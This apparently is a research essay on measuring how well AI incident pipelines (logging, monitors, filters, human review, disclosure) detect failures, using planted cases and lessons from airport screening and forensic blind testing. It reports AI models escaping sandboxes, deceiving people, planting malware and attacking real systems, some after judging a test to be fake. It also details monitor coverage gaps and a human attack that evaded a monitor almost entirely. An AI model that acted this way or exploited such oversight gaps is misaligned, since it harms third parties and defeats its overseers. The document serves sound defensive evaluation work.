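AI incidents only partly meet the first condition. An operator can record a conversation's language, its length and how openly the harm appears in the text, then measure a detection rate for each combination. But there is no established equivalent of signal strength. A monitor might flag one piece of dangerous advice but, because of different wording, miss another that is just as dangerous.

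The second condition is realistic for failures that are visible within a single conversation, since an operator can stage both blatant and subtle versions. It is much harder to stage a failure whose harm appears months later or depends on how a real person reacts, and an operator can't deliberately stage a type of failure that nobody has thought of.

A count of all AI incidents cannot meet the third condition. A company's detection pipeline has no chance of finding a failure in activity it does not monitor, such as a downloaded model running on someone else's computer. Even in monitored activity, some failures leave no evidence in the logs, for example when a user follows plausible but wrong advice and never reports the result. The method can at most estimate the number of incidents of the kinds the pipeline can detect.

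That estimate would also need regular updating. Christiansen and colleagues found that detection rates differed greatly between versions of the Kepler pipeline, and they insist that astronomers correct each catalogue with the rates from the version that produced it. An operator that replaced its monitor or changed its filters would have to plant a new set of cases.

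## When planting changes the search or is recognised as a test

Planted cases can change the search they are supposed to measure. People who expect tests may look harder at every case, or only at the cases they recognise as tests. Planting also makes positive cases more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones.

The error in the estimate depends on which cases become easier to find. If planting helps the search find planted and real cases equally, the measured detection rate is correct during planting but too high for the months before and after. If it helps only with the planted cases, the rate is too high during planting as well, and the tester will underestimate how many real cases the search misses.

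### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the *prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

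At these rates, a tester who planted targets in half of the images would badly underestimate how many real targets searchers miss. Suppose searchers find 70 of 100 real targets during ordinary work, when targets are rare. The tester measures a detection rate of 93 per cent in the planted session, estimates that there are 70 / 0.93, or about 75, real targets, and concludes that the searchers missed about five, when they actually missed 30.

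Rarity also makes people less willing to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, searchers find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. They look at fewer objects in an image and decide sooner that it is clear. A tester should therefore count false alarms as well as finds, because a rise in both during planting suggests that reviewers have become more willing to report things.

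Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough not to raise the share of cancers much. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in the session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this work for a clinical miss rate as high as 30 per cent. The mammograms were the same in both settings, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. But rarity may not be the only cause, since radiologists may read differently when no patient is waiting for the result.

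How often a type of target appears also affects how well searchers find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Planting many examples of one kind of AI failure might therefore help reviewers find that kind without helping them find others. If half of 100 real failures were of the planted kind, and reviewers found 92 per cent of those but only 27 per cent of the rest, they would find about 60 in all. Dividing that by 0.92, the detection rate for the planted kind, would give an estimated total of 65.

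Planting does not reliably improve a search. *Individual differences* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs, making them respond more slowly and adding common targets to help them notice rare ones. The only change that helped was placing bursts of frequent targets with feedback among long stretches of rare targets without it, and this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted "catch trials" were no better at raising sensitivity than having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), which studies planted trials as a remedy, calls the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn.

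### Fictional threats in airport X-ray images

Many airports constantly use *threat image projection*, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Like SAGE's artificial aircraft, the added images are meant both to improve the search, by making threats more common and showing screeners how they are doing, and to measure it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports record each screener's detection rate. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports whose rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

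Because the planting never stops, any extra alertness it causes is part of the normal search, but the airport still needs to know whether screeners recognise the planted images. In interviews, screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that some images showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse, and that in others the threat seemed to pass through another object.

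The researchers then took 600 planted images from one European airport, where screeners had a detection rate of 88 per cent, and asked 51 screeners to rate them. After correcting for the extra missed images they had deliberately included, they found that 24 per cent had visible artefacts, 26 per cent showed an unrealistic scenario and 34 per cent had at least one of these problems. The problems affected 65 per cent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with the threat in a bag.

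Recognition can raise a detection rate considerably. If screeners recognise a share q of the planted images and always report those, and they find the others at a rate p, the measured rate is q + (1 − q)p. Solving for p gives

p = (measured rate − q) / (1 − q)

If the measured rate is 88 per cent and q is 34 per cent, p is about 82 per cent. The miss rate would then be about 18 per cent instead of 12.

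This is probably close to the worst case for that airport. The raters knew that every image contained a planted threat and could display a frame around it, so their answers do not show how many they would have recognised at work. In bag images, the problems were also less common when the threat was hard to see, so screeners would probably have found many of the odd-looking threats anyway.

### Blind and declared tests

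Forensic laboratories test their analysts with samples whose correct answers are known. Analysts know when they are taking a *declared* test, whereas a *blind* test is presented to them as an ordinary case. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reports that 98 per cent of American forensic laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test in 2014, but only 10 per cent ran blind ones.

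Laboratories tend to do better on tests they know about. Mejia and colleagues describe two comparisons from the 1970s, covering 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories, in which analysts missed more drugs in blind samples than in declared ones. False positives were more common in the blind samples in one comparison but less common in the other. In 2001, two large state laboratories that measured lead in blood made more errors on blind samples, and the researchers suspected that staff had made special efforts on the declared ones.

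Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent both declared and blind samples to 50 commercial laboratories. Again the laboratories seemed to miss more drugs in the blind samples, though the researchers had significant difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the two sets of results.

A test can expose a poor search even when reviewers know about it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) compares proficiency testing to checking an instrument's calibration, where a pass does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but a failure undermines any claim to accuracy. If reviewers who know they are being tested miss 40 per cent of staged AI failures, they probably miss at least that share of similar real ones.

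The Houston Forensic Science Center has run blind tests since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center's staff completed 901 planted cases by the end of 2018. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's work. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 (6 per cent) as tests, including 11 per cent of the seized drugs cases and 3 per cent of the toxicology cases.

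Staff often recognised the test cases from details unrelated to the evidence itself. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several toxicology kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar where normal use would not leave them.

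All 901 results were satisfactory. By the earlier rule of 3/n, this would rule out an error rate much above 0.3 per cent for cases like these, but only for the kinds of error that the laboratory counted. A drugs case counted as satisfactory if the analyst reported the expected substance, even though in one such case the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a request for fingerprint processing. The laboratory added another check afterwards.

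A later report on the firearms tests, *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), found no wrong identification or elimination in 51 cases. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 (43 per cent) of the 529 comparisons where the items were known to come from the same gun or from different guns. (The report gives 40.3 per cent because it divides by 558, which includes 29 items unsuitable for comparison.) The laboratory accepted these answers because it had deliberately submitted some poor-quality evidence, and examiners should not guess. An operator who stages AI failures needs to decide beforehand whether "unclear" counts as a find, because counting it could raise a detection rate from 57 to 100 per cent.

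### Hazards and safeguards

A planted case can remain in the system after the test. In software, this leaves a fault in the product. In a forensic laboratory, it could put an innocent volunteer's fingerprints or DNA into a criminal database, and in an AI company it could put an invented incident into the official record. Leftover cases can also distort the estimate. Suppose a pipeline finds 73 of 100 staged failures and 20 real ones, so the estimated number of real failures is 20 / 0.73, or about 27. If seven of the staged failures lose their labels and the operator counts them as real, the estimate rises to about 37.

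Houston prevents this by keeping planted evidence out of national databases, but that limits what it can test. Its fingerprint tests use only property and nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory searches those prints in a local database. Its DNA tests end after analysis and interpretation. An operator who stages an AI incident faces a similar limit when disclosing it, because the final report would be false unless the recipient knew about the test.

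The planted case may also be faulty. Houston's quality staff once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. On another occasion they submitted a cigarette with too little of a drug on it to detect. Someone should therefore re-examine every planted case that the search does not find before counting it as a miss.

Planting also takes staff time. Houston aims to plant cases equal to 5 per cent of each section's monthly casework, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. For AI failures, planting 5 per cent could also change the search. If reviewers read 10,000 records a month, of which 10 contain real failures, adding 500 staged failures would raise the prevalence from 0.1 to almost 5 per cent. Adding five a month would disturb the search much less, but it would take 16 months to collect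 the 80 cases that, as calculated earlier, are needed to estimate a detection rate near 30 per cent to within 10 points. The operator might replace its monitor several times in that period.

Staging harm also raises ethical problems. A graphic staged conversation may distress a reviewer as much as a real one. A staged suicide threat could lead someone to call the police, or delay help for a real user. Reviewers should at least know that the operator runs blind tests and agree to this in advance, though they cannot know which cases are tests. Somebody who can identify a staged case must also be available whenever a reviewer might escalate one.

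The main safeguard is a sealed register that only a small separate team can read. Before planting a case, the tester records what it contains, where it is and what the correct response would be. Mejia and colleagues recommend a flag in the case-management system that only quality staff can see. Houston marks some planted bullets with ink visible only under ultraviolet light, but Neuman and colleagues still had to exclude 12 comparisons because nobody had marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off.

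The tester should add planted cases one at a time, at random times, and send them to reviewers who do not sit together. Some should be harmless, like the 50 normal mammograms in the clinic. If all were harmful, a reviewer who recognised a test would also know the answer. After the review, the tester removes each planted case from the record or permanently labels it as a test, then checks the register to confirm that none was missed.

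The tester also needs to know which cases the reviewers recognised. The Houston laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a planted case and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts' explanations of what gave a case away help the laboratory make better ones, but Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Asking reviewers after they close a case whether they suspected it was planted might disturb the search less. The tester can then report the detection rate with and without the recognised cases. The rate without them may be too low, because reviewers cannot recognise a planted case they overlooked.

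### Prepared records and live models

An operator can plant an AI failure by inserting a prepared record into the logs, much as an airport adds the image of a bomb to the image of a bag. The operator knows exactly what went wrong in the record, and nobody suffers the harm it describes. But because the operator inserts the record directly, finding it does not show that the system would have logged a real failure. The record also has to look genuine, because a reviewer or an AI monitor could recognise it as a test if the account has no history or the user's messages read like a language model's.

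People who review a monitor's flags might become more alert when failures are common, but the monitor itself will not change if it judges each record separately with fixed settings. Planted records can also displace real ones. If reviewers have time for only the 100 most suspicious records each day and five of those are planted, reviewers miss five real records they would otherwise have checked.

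The alternative is to set up a situation in which a live model misbehaves. This tests the logging too, and the record contains real model behaviour. However, the operator cannot know beforehand how many failures will occur, and someone has to judge whether each run failed. If the judge overlooks the same subtle failures as the monitor, those failures are left out of both the planted total and the misses, and the estimated detection rate is too high. The model may also recognise the test.

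In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published simulated replications of cybersecurity incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The incidents began as exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet, so they also show the danger of live staging. An automated auditor ran the main replication, in which a model had to find a secret on a simulated network but the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did anything such as fake an identity, plant malicious software, deceive a person or break into a third party's system.

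In another scenario, models had tasks they could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. A third scenario recreated part of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Model | Severely harmful action (150 runs) | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
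| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

In every severely harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76 per cent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning. In the other 24 per cent, it described the computer systems as real but the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

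Anthropic warns against reading the 82 per cent as a rate for ordinary use. The auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions. The models were also right that the environment was simulated, and believing this seems to make them more willing to act harmfully. If the simulation contained obvious clues, such as "human" messages plainly written by a language model, the models' conclusion was justified and their actions are less worrying. Anthropic also suggests that the newer models' harmful actions may instead have been genuinely misaligned, because facing an impossible task biased the models' reasoning.

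Recognising a test can bias the failure rate in either direction. Laboratory analysts work more carefully when they know about a test, and Anthropic expects that future models may also behave better when they detect an evaluation. In these simulations, however, models seem to have behaved worse because they believed nothing was real. A model's written statements about its beliefs are also weak evidence of what it has recognised. Anthropic at first took such statements in the real incidents largely at face value, and later said that it should not have based such strong claims on them.

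The results also depended heavily on the scenario. In another experiment, Anthropic gave its models transcripts of the real incidents, cut off just before a harmful step, and let them take the next turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time with one transcript and almost never with another. In the Hugging Face scenario, none of the production models attacked, so an operator would have had no failures to send through a detection pipeline. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Such a model would supply failures, but they might differ from those of the model customers use.

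None of these percentages is a detection rate. Mythos 5's 82 per cent means that about 123 of 150 runs contained a severely harmful action. To measure detection, an operator would still have to send those 123 records through the pipeline and count how many it caught. Each record contains reasoning that the situation is fake, which could lead a monitor to conclude that no real harm occurred. Deleting that reasoning would prevent this, but it would also give the monitor less information than it normally has.

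## Where planted cases can enter an AI incident pipeline

A planted case tests only the steps after the point where it enters the pipeline. A prepared transcript inserted into the logs does not test the logging. If the tester gives the transcript straight to a reviewer, it does not test the monitor or the filters either.

The table follows the detection pipeline step by step and adds a public database, which may record the incident after the company discloses it.

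| Step tested first | What the tester plants | Who could plant it | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | A harmless scripted action, or a staged situation for a live model | Infrastructure staff, or outsiders with inside access | Whether the activity leaves a record |
| Monitor | A prepared transcript | The monitor's developers, or an outside tester | The share flagged |
| Filters | A transcript that the monitor has flagged | Staff who run the review queue | The share of correct flags that survive |
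| Human review | A flagged transcript and its summary | A small separate team | The share that reviewers judge serious |
| Escalation | A case that a reviewer has confirmed | Senior safety staff, or an outside evaluator | Whether it reaches someone who can act, and how soon |
| Disclosure | A written exercise | Compliance staff, or an auditor | Whether the company would report it |
| Public database | A test article | The database's maintainers | Whether the database would record it |

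Outsiders can test the early steps only if the company gives them access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

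### A worked example

Suppose a company's AI agents fail 1,000 times in a year. The pipeline covers 60 per cent of these failures, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the covered failures. The filters keep 80 per cent of the flagged failures, and reviewers escalate 75 per cent of what they receive.

| Step | Rate | Failures left | Failures lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Monitor | 90% | 540 | 60 |
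| Filters | 80% | 432 | 108 |
| Reviewers | 75% | 324 | 108 |

The end-to-end rate is 32 per cent, but people usually quote the monitor's 90 per cent. The monitor is the easiest step to test, and in this example it loses the fewest failures. A perfect monitor would raise the end-to-end rate only to 36 per cent, while extending coverage from 60 to 90 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

If a tester inserted transcripts into the logs, reviewers would escalate 54 per cent of them. They would escalate 60 per cent of inserted transcripts that the monitor had already flagged, and 75 per cent of those sent directly to reviewers. All three figures would be accurate for the steps tested, but much higher than the chance that a real failure passes every step of the pipeline and is escalated.

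The rates can be multiplied only if each one describes the failures that reach its step. Coverage causes the most trouble because companies measure it as a share of activity, but the calculation requires a share of failures. If failures were twice as common in the unmonitored 40 per cent of activity as in the rest, monitoring would cover only 43 per cent of them, and the end-to-end rate would be 23 per cent.

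For the later steps, the tester can avoid this problem by following the same planted cases all the way through. Of 100 transcripts inserted into the logs, the monitor would flag about 90, the filters would keep 72 and reviewers would escalate 54. The tester could see at which step each of the other 46 dropped out. The estimate would still be imprecise, since 54 out of 100 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 64 per cent.

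### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Most published evidence concerns *offline monitoring*, in which monitors read transcripts of AI agents' work after the agents have acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews how companies test this monitoring on the agents they use internally. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. The companies check whether the monitors flag these transcripts. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

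Anthropic publishes the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flag. GovAI objects that later filters can discard a flagged transcript, so this share does not measure how many attacks reach a human reviewer.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI's comparison is a form of tagging and has the weakness described earlier, that two searchers may miss the same faults. If employees reported 20 failures and all 20 were among 500 that the monitor had found, the tagging formula would give a total of 500, implying that the monitor had missed nothing, even if both had missed many subtle failures.

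Another OpenAI figure mixes planted and real cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in five months, and that many came from internal red-teaming, in which staff test a system by attacking it. Outsiders cannot work out the number of real cases without knowing how many of these conversations came from red-teaming. To calculate a detection rate, they would also need the number of red-team cases that triggered no alert.

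GovAI recommends that companies:

- report the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
- report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures would give an end-to-end rate. In the worked example they are 60 per cent, 72 per cent (the monitor and filters together) and 75 per cent, which gives 32 per cent. The result would still depend on the last recommendation, because a pipeline may treat a real attack differently from an unrealistic synthetic one.

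*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the whole pipeline at once. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of a company's agent activity and report the share that got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. In the example, this miss rate would be 68 per cent. A single figure is harder to misread than a list of rates, but the company would also need the rate for each step to know which one to repair.

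### Logging and coverage

High monitoring coverage of one kind of activity can hide a gap in another. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported monitoring more than 99.9 per cent of traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to such evaluations. Logs can also be incomplete. Investigators estimated that about 10 per cent of agent activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early.

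METR's assessment found that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed every call to a subagent, a helper that another agent starts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic, which rud.is tabulates in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Some monitors read only the model's output, while others also read the prompt.

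| Internal activity | Share checked | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent tools | All | Output |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | Output |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | Prompt and output |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Prompt and output |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | Prompt and output |

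These rates apply to single pieces of output, so a failure's chance of being checked depends on its length. If a monitor checks each action independently with probability r, the chance that it checks at least one of k actions is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

At a sampling rate of 25 per cent, the chance of sampling at least one action from a failure is 25 per cent if the failure consists of one action and 94 per cent if it consists of ten. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance for a ten-action failure is only 2 per cent. A tester whose planted failures span more actions than real ones will therefore overestimate coverage.

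The rates have also changed since that report. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use. It acknowledged that the earlier work had not covered evaluations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

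To test coverage, a tester can run a scripted agent that does something harmless and recognisable, such as creating a file with a particular name, and check whether the action appears in the logs and whether a monitor reads it. The tester should repeat this for every type of account, tool and test environment.

To find all of these, the tester needs a list from outside the logs, such as billing records for computing time, because the logs leave out any activity that nobody recorded. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring, and staff learned what the agents were doing only after one agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Even a deliberate search can start from an incomplete list. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like those in its cybersecurity tests, and later found another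 set of transcripts in which models had also had internet access.

A detector can also be switched off for part of the traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), classifiers meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months. Rud.is explains that the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags. During that time, a tester could have measured a high detection rate by sending dangerous requests straight to the classifier, but would have exposed the gap by sending them through a contractor's account. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

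### Testing the monitor

In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged several sets of planted cases. One source of these cases was SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model tries to complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one.

| Planted cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
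| SHADE-Arena attempts by models using extended reasoning | 97% |
| Single passages of synthetic misaligned reasoning | 72% |
| METR's most successful human-designed attack strategy | About 0% |

The 72 per cent figure came from the monitor that read only the model's output, and the other three figures came from the one that also read prompts. Each monitor flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic.

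Depending on the choice of planted cases, the detection rate can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. An average over all four sets would have no clear meaning, because nobody knows how often a misaligned model would produce each kind of case. The METR figure comes from a person who had studied the monitor and was trying to defeat it. Anthropic considered its models unlikely to exploit the monitoring system's weaknesses without being told about them, partly because the models did not mention the known weaknesses when asked to guess. This is some reason to give the METR result less weight for current models, but only if their answers were candid.

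Known failures are convenient to plant, but they carry the same bias described earlier for old software faults. Charnock and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested its training monitors on known reward hacks (tricks that earn a model its reward without doing the task properly), the monitors reliably detected about 90 per cent of them.

When a failure is planted in a real agent transcript, the tester has to imitate only the failure, as with the simulated planets in real telescope data. Pistillo and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with failures of varying severity to test automatic reviewers at both companies.

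Reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts can reveal missed failures without planted cases, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that human owners of AI systems do this. But failures are rare. If one unflagged transcript in 100,000 contains a failure, someone who reads 1,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one.

Sampling risky activity more heavily helps, but the tester must reweight the results to match the normal mix of traffic. Suppose risky work makes up 10 per cent of unflagged traffic and 90 per cent of the sample, and reviewers find failures in 2 per cent of the risky transcripts and 0.1 per cent of the others. The failure rate is about 1.8 per cent in the sample but only 0.29 per cent across all unflagged traffic.

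### Filters and human review

Filters exist because monitors produce far more flags than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, or one in 2,000. In the system Anthropic described in April, a second stage removed 95 per cent of one monitor's flags. An automatic summariser then helped select the most concerning cases for researchers.

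Anthropic tested this second stage by adding five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise to one day's traffic. It forwarded four of them. The test directly measures the step GovAI found missing from the companies' reporting, but five transcripts is a very small sample. The exact 95 per cent interval for the proportion forwarded runs from 28 to more than 99 per cent. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filters for its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real problems the new versions would discard.

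*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the August risk report's finding that the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, also discarded most of the true positives. Mowshowitz considers this probably acceptable if the losses are close to random, since enough cases would survive to reveal a problem, but not if they follow a predictable pattern.

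That argument works for discovering that a model has a bad habit. If filters keep 40 per cent of true cases and the model misbehaves five times, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one case survives, provided the losses are independent. The argument does not work for counting incidents, because the filters still remove 60 per cent of them.

Limited reviewing time also limits the detection rate. If reviewers read 50 transcripts a week and 100 real failures occur that week, at least half will go unread even if the filters rank every case correctly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read them, though they could probably work faster in an emergency. A detection rate measured with a few planted cases in a quiet week will therefore be too high for a week with an incident that large.

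Neither company has published a test of its human reviewers, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic wrote that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic reported in its August post that people had wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. These reviewers were judging training tasks rather than agents' behaviour, so their mistakes don't show how often incident reviewers are wrong.

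To measure that rate, a small team could add transcripts with known answers to the normal review queue, using the blind-testing safeguards described earlier. The harmless ones should be transcripts that a monitor would flag. If reviewers normally see summaries, the automatic summariser should write them for the planted cases too, because a tester's summary might mention a problem that the summariser would have left out.

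### Escalation and disclosure

A case that a reviewer has confirmed may still never reach someone with the authority to act. To check this, a tester can give a confirmed case to the person who normally receives such reports and record whether it gets that far. The time this takes matters as much as the result. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company should set a deadline before the test and count a case that arrives late as a miss.

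Disclosure is harder to test because a company cannot send an invented incident to a regulator, but it can give its staff a written scenario and ask whom they would notify and when. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the legal deadlines that such an exercise could use. The European Union's AI Act allows 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

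Whether a planted case should be reported depends on the law. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, while California's covers some deceptive behaviour by a model even when it causes no harm. A scenario in which an agent deceives its developer but harms nobody could therefore have to be reported in California but not in Europe.

An exercise shows what staff do when they know no real report will follow. An auditor with access to the company's internal records can measure actual disclosure by counting the reportable incidents and how many of them the company reported. This needs no planted cases, because both numbers are known.

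### Public databases

A public database can also include failures that the company's pipeline missed. In the worked example, 324 of 1,000 failures reach escalation. If the company disclosed half of them and a database recorded 80 per cent of those, about 130 would appear in the database. If users and journalists reported 5 per cent of the other 676 to the database, they would add about 34 more. A database's detection rate therefore can't be calculated just by multiplying the rates for the steps inside the company.

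Testing both routes from the beginning is not an option because it would mean staging harm in the world. People could get hurt, and an invented incident in a newspaper would deceive readers and might end up in other databases as fact. The alternatives test only part of the process.

One way to plant cases is to send test articles to the software that sorts the news. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, monitors reputable media for reports of AI harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. Each OECD entry results from a decision that a test could examine. For example, the OECD's entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) covers a company's risk report and includes an explanation of why the monitor labelled it an incident or hazard.

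The maintainers could run a private copy of the classifier on articles with known correct labels. They could take reports of real incidents, change the names and details, and vary one feature at a time, such as the language or whether anyone was hurt. They would also need articles about AI that describe no incident, to count false alarms. As with disclosure, they must first choose a definition of an incident, because the AI Incident Database accepts near misses and the OECD's definition requires harm. The test would measure the detection rate for published articles, but not how many incidents journalists never reported.

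Another approach is to compile a list of AI incidents from court rulings or regulators' decisions and count how many appear in the database. If 30 of 120 do, the database contains 25 per cent of incidents of that kind. This is another form of tagging, and it has a similar bias. A case that ends in court is more likely to attract press coverage than one that ends with a complaint to customer service, so the database probably contains a smaller share of all incidents. The ruling may also have led someone to add the incident to the database. Counting only entries made before the ruling would remove that effect.

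### Who finds AI incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They started from a copy of the AI Incident Database with 1,365 records and excluded cases such as deliberate misuse, scams and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring had found only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings had revealed the other 456.

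Internal monitoring may find more than 5 per cent of failures. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the database probably underrepresents incidents that companies detect and resolve before the public hears of them. Suppose that monitoring catches 1,000 of 2,000 failures, and that 20 of those it catches and 400 of those it misses become public. Monitoring would then account for 20 of the 420 public incidents, about 5 per cent, although it caught 50 per cent of all failures.

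Records from inside companies differ greatly from the public database. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent. Monitors would then account for most of the rest. Cloud operators are likely to record the problems their monitors catch, including technical faults that no newspaper would report, so this sample probably overstates the share found by monitoring as much as the public database understates it.

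Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 real incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers and companies' public accounts of what went wrong. In 19 of them (53 per cent), the failure was silent, meaning that no alert revealed it and people found it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. In one case Bajaj describes, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger about a refund policy that did not exist, and nothing in the system checked the answer against the airline's real policy.

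Bajaj's selection could bias the share of silent failures in either direction. Court cases over-represent failures that went on long enough to harm someone, which makes silent ones more common in the sample than among all failures. But the sample leaves out failures that nobody ever discovered, which are also silent, and including them would raise the share.

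## What real AI incidents show about detection rates

Real incidents can serve as a check on detection rates measured with planted cases. Someone has to find the incidents by another route and then run the detectors on their records. Anthropic did this in 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Four of them led to real attacks:

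- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
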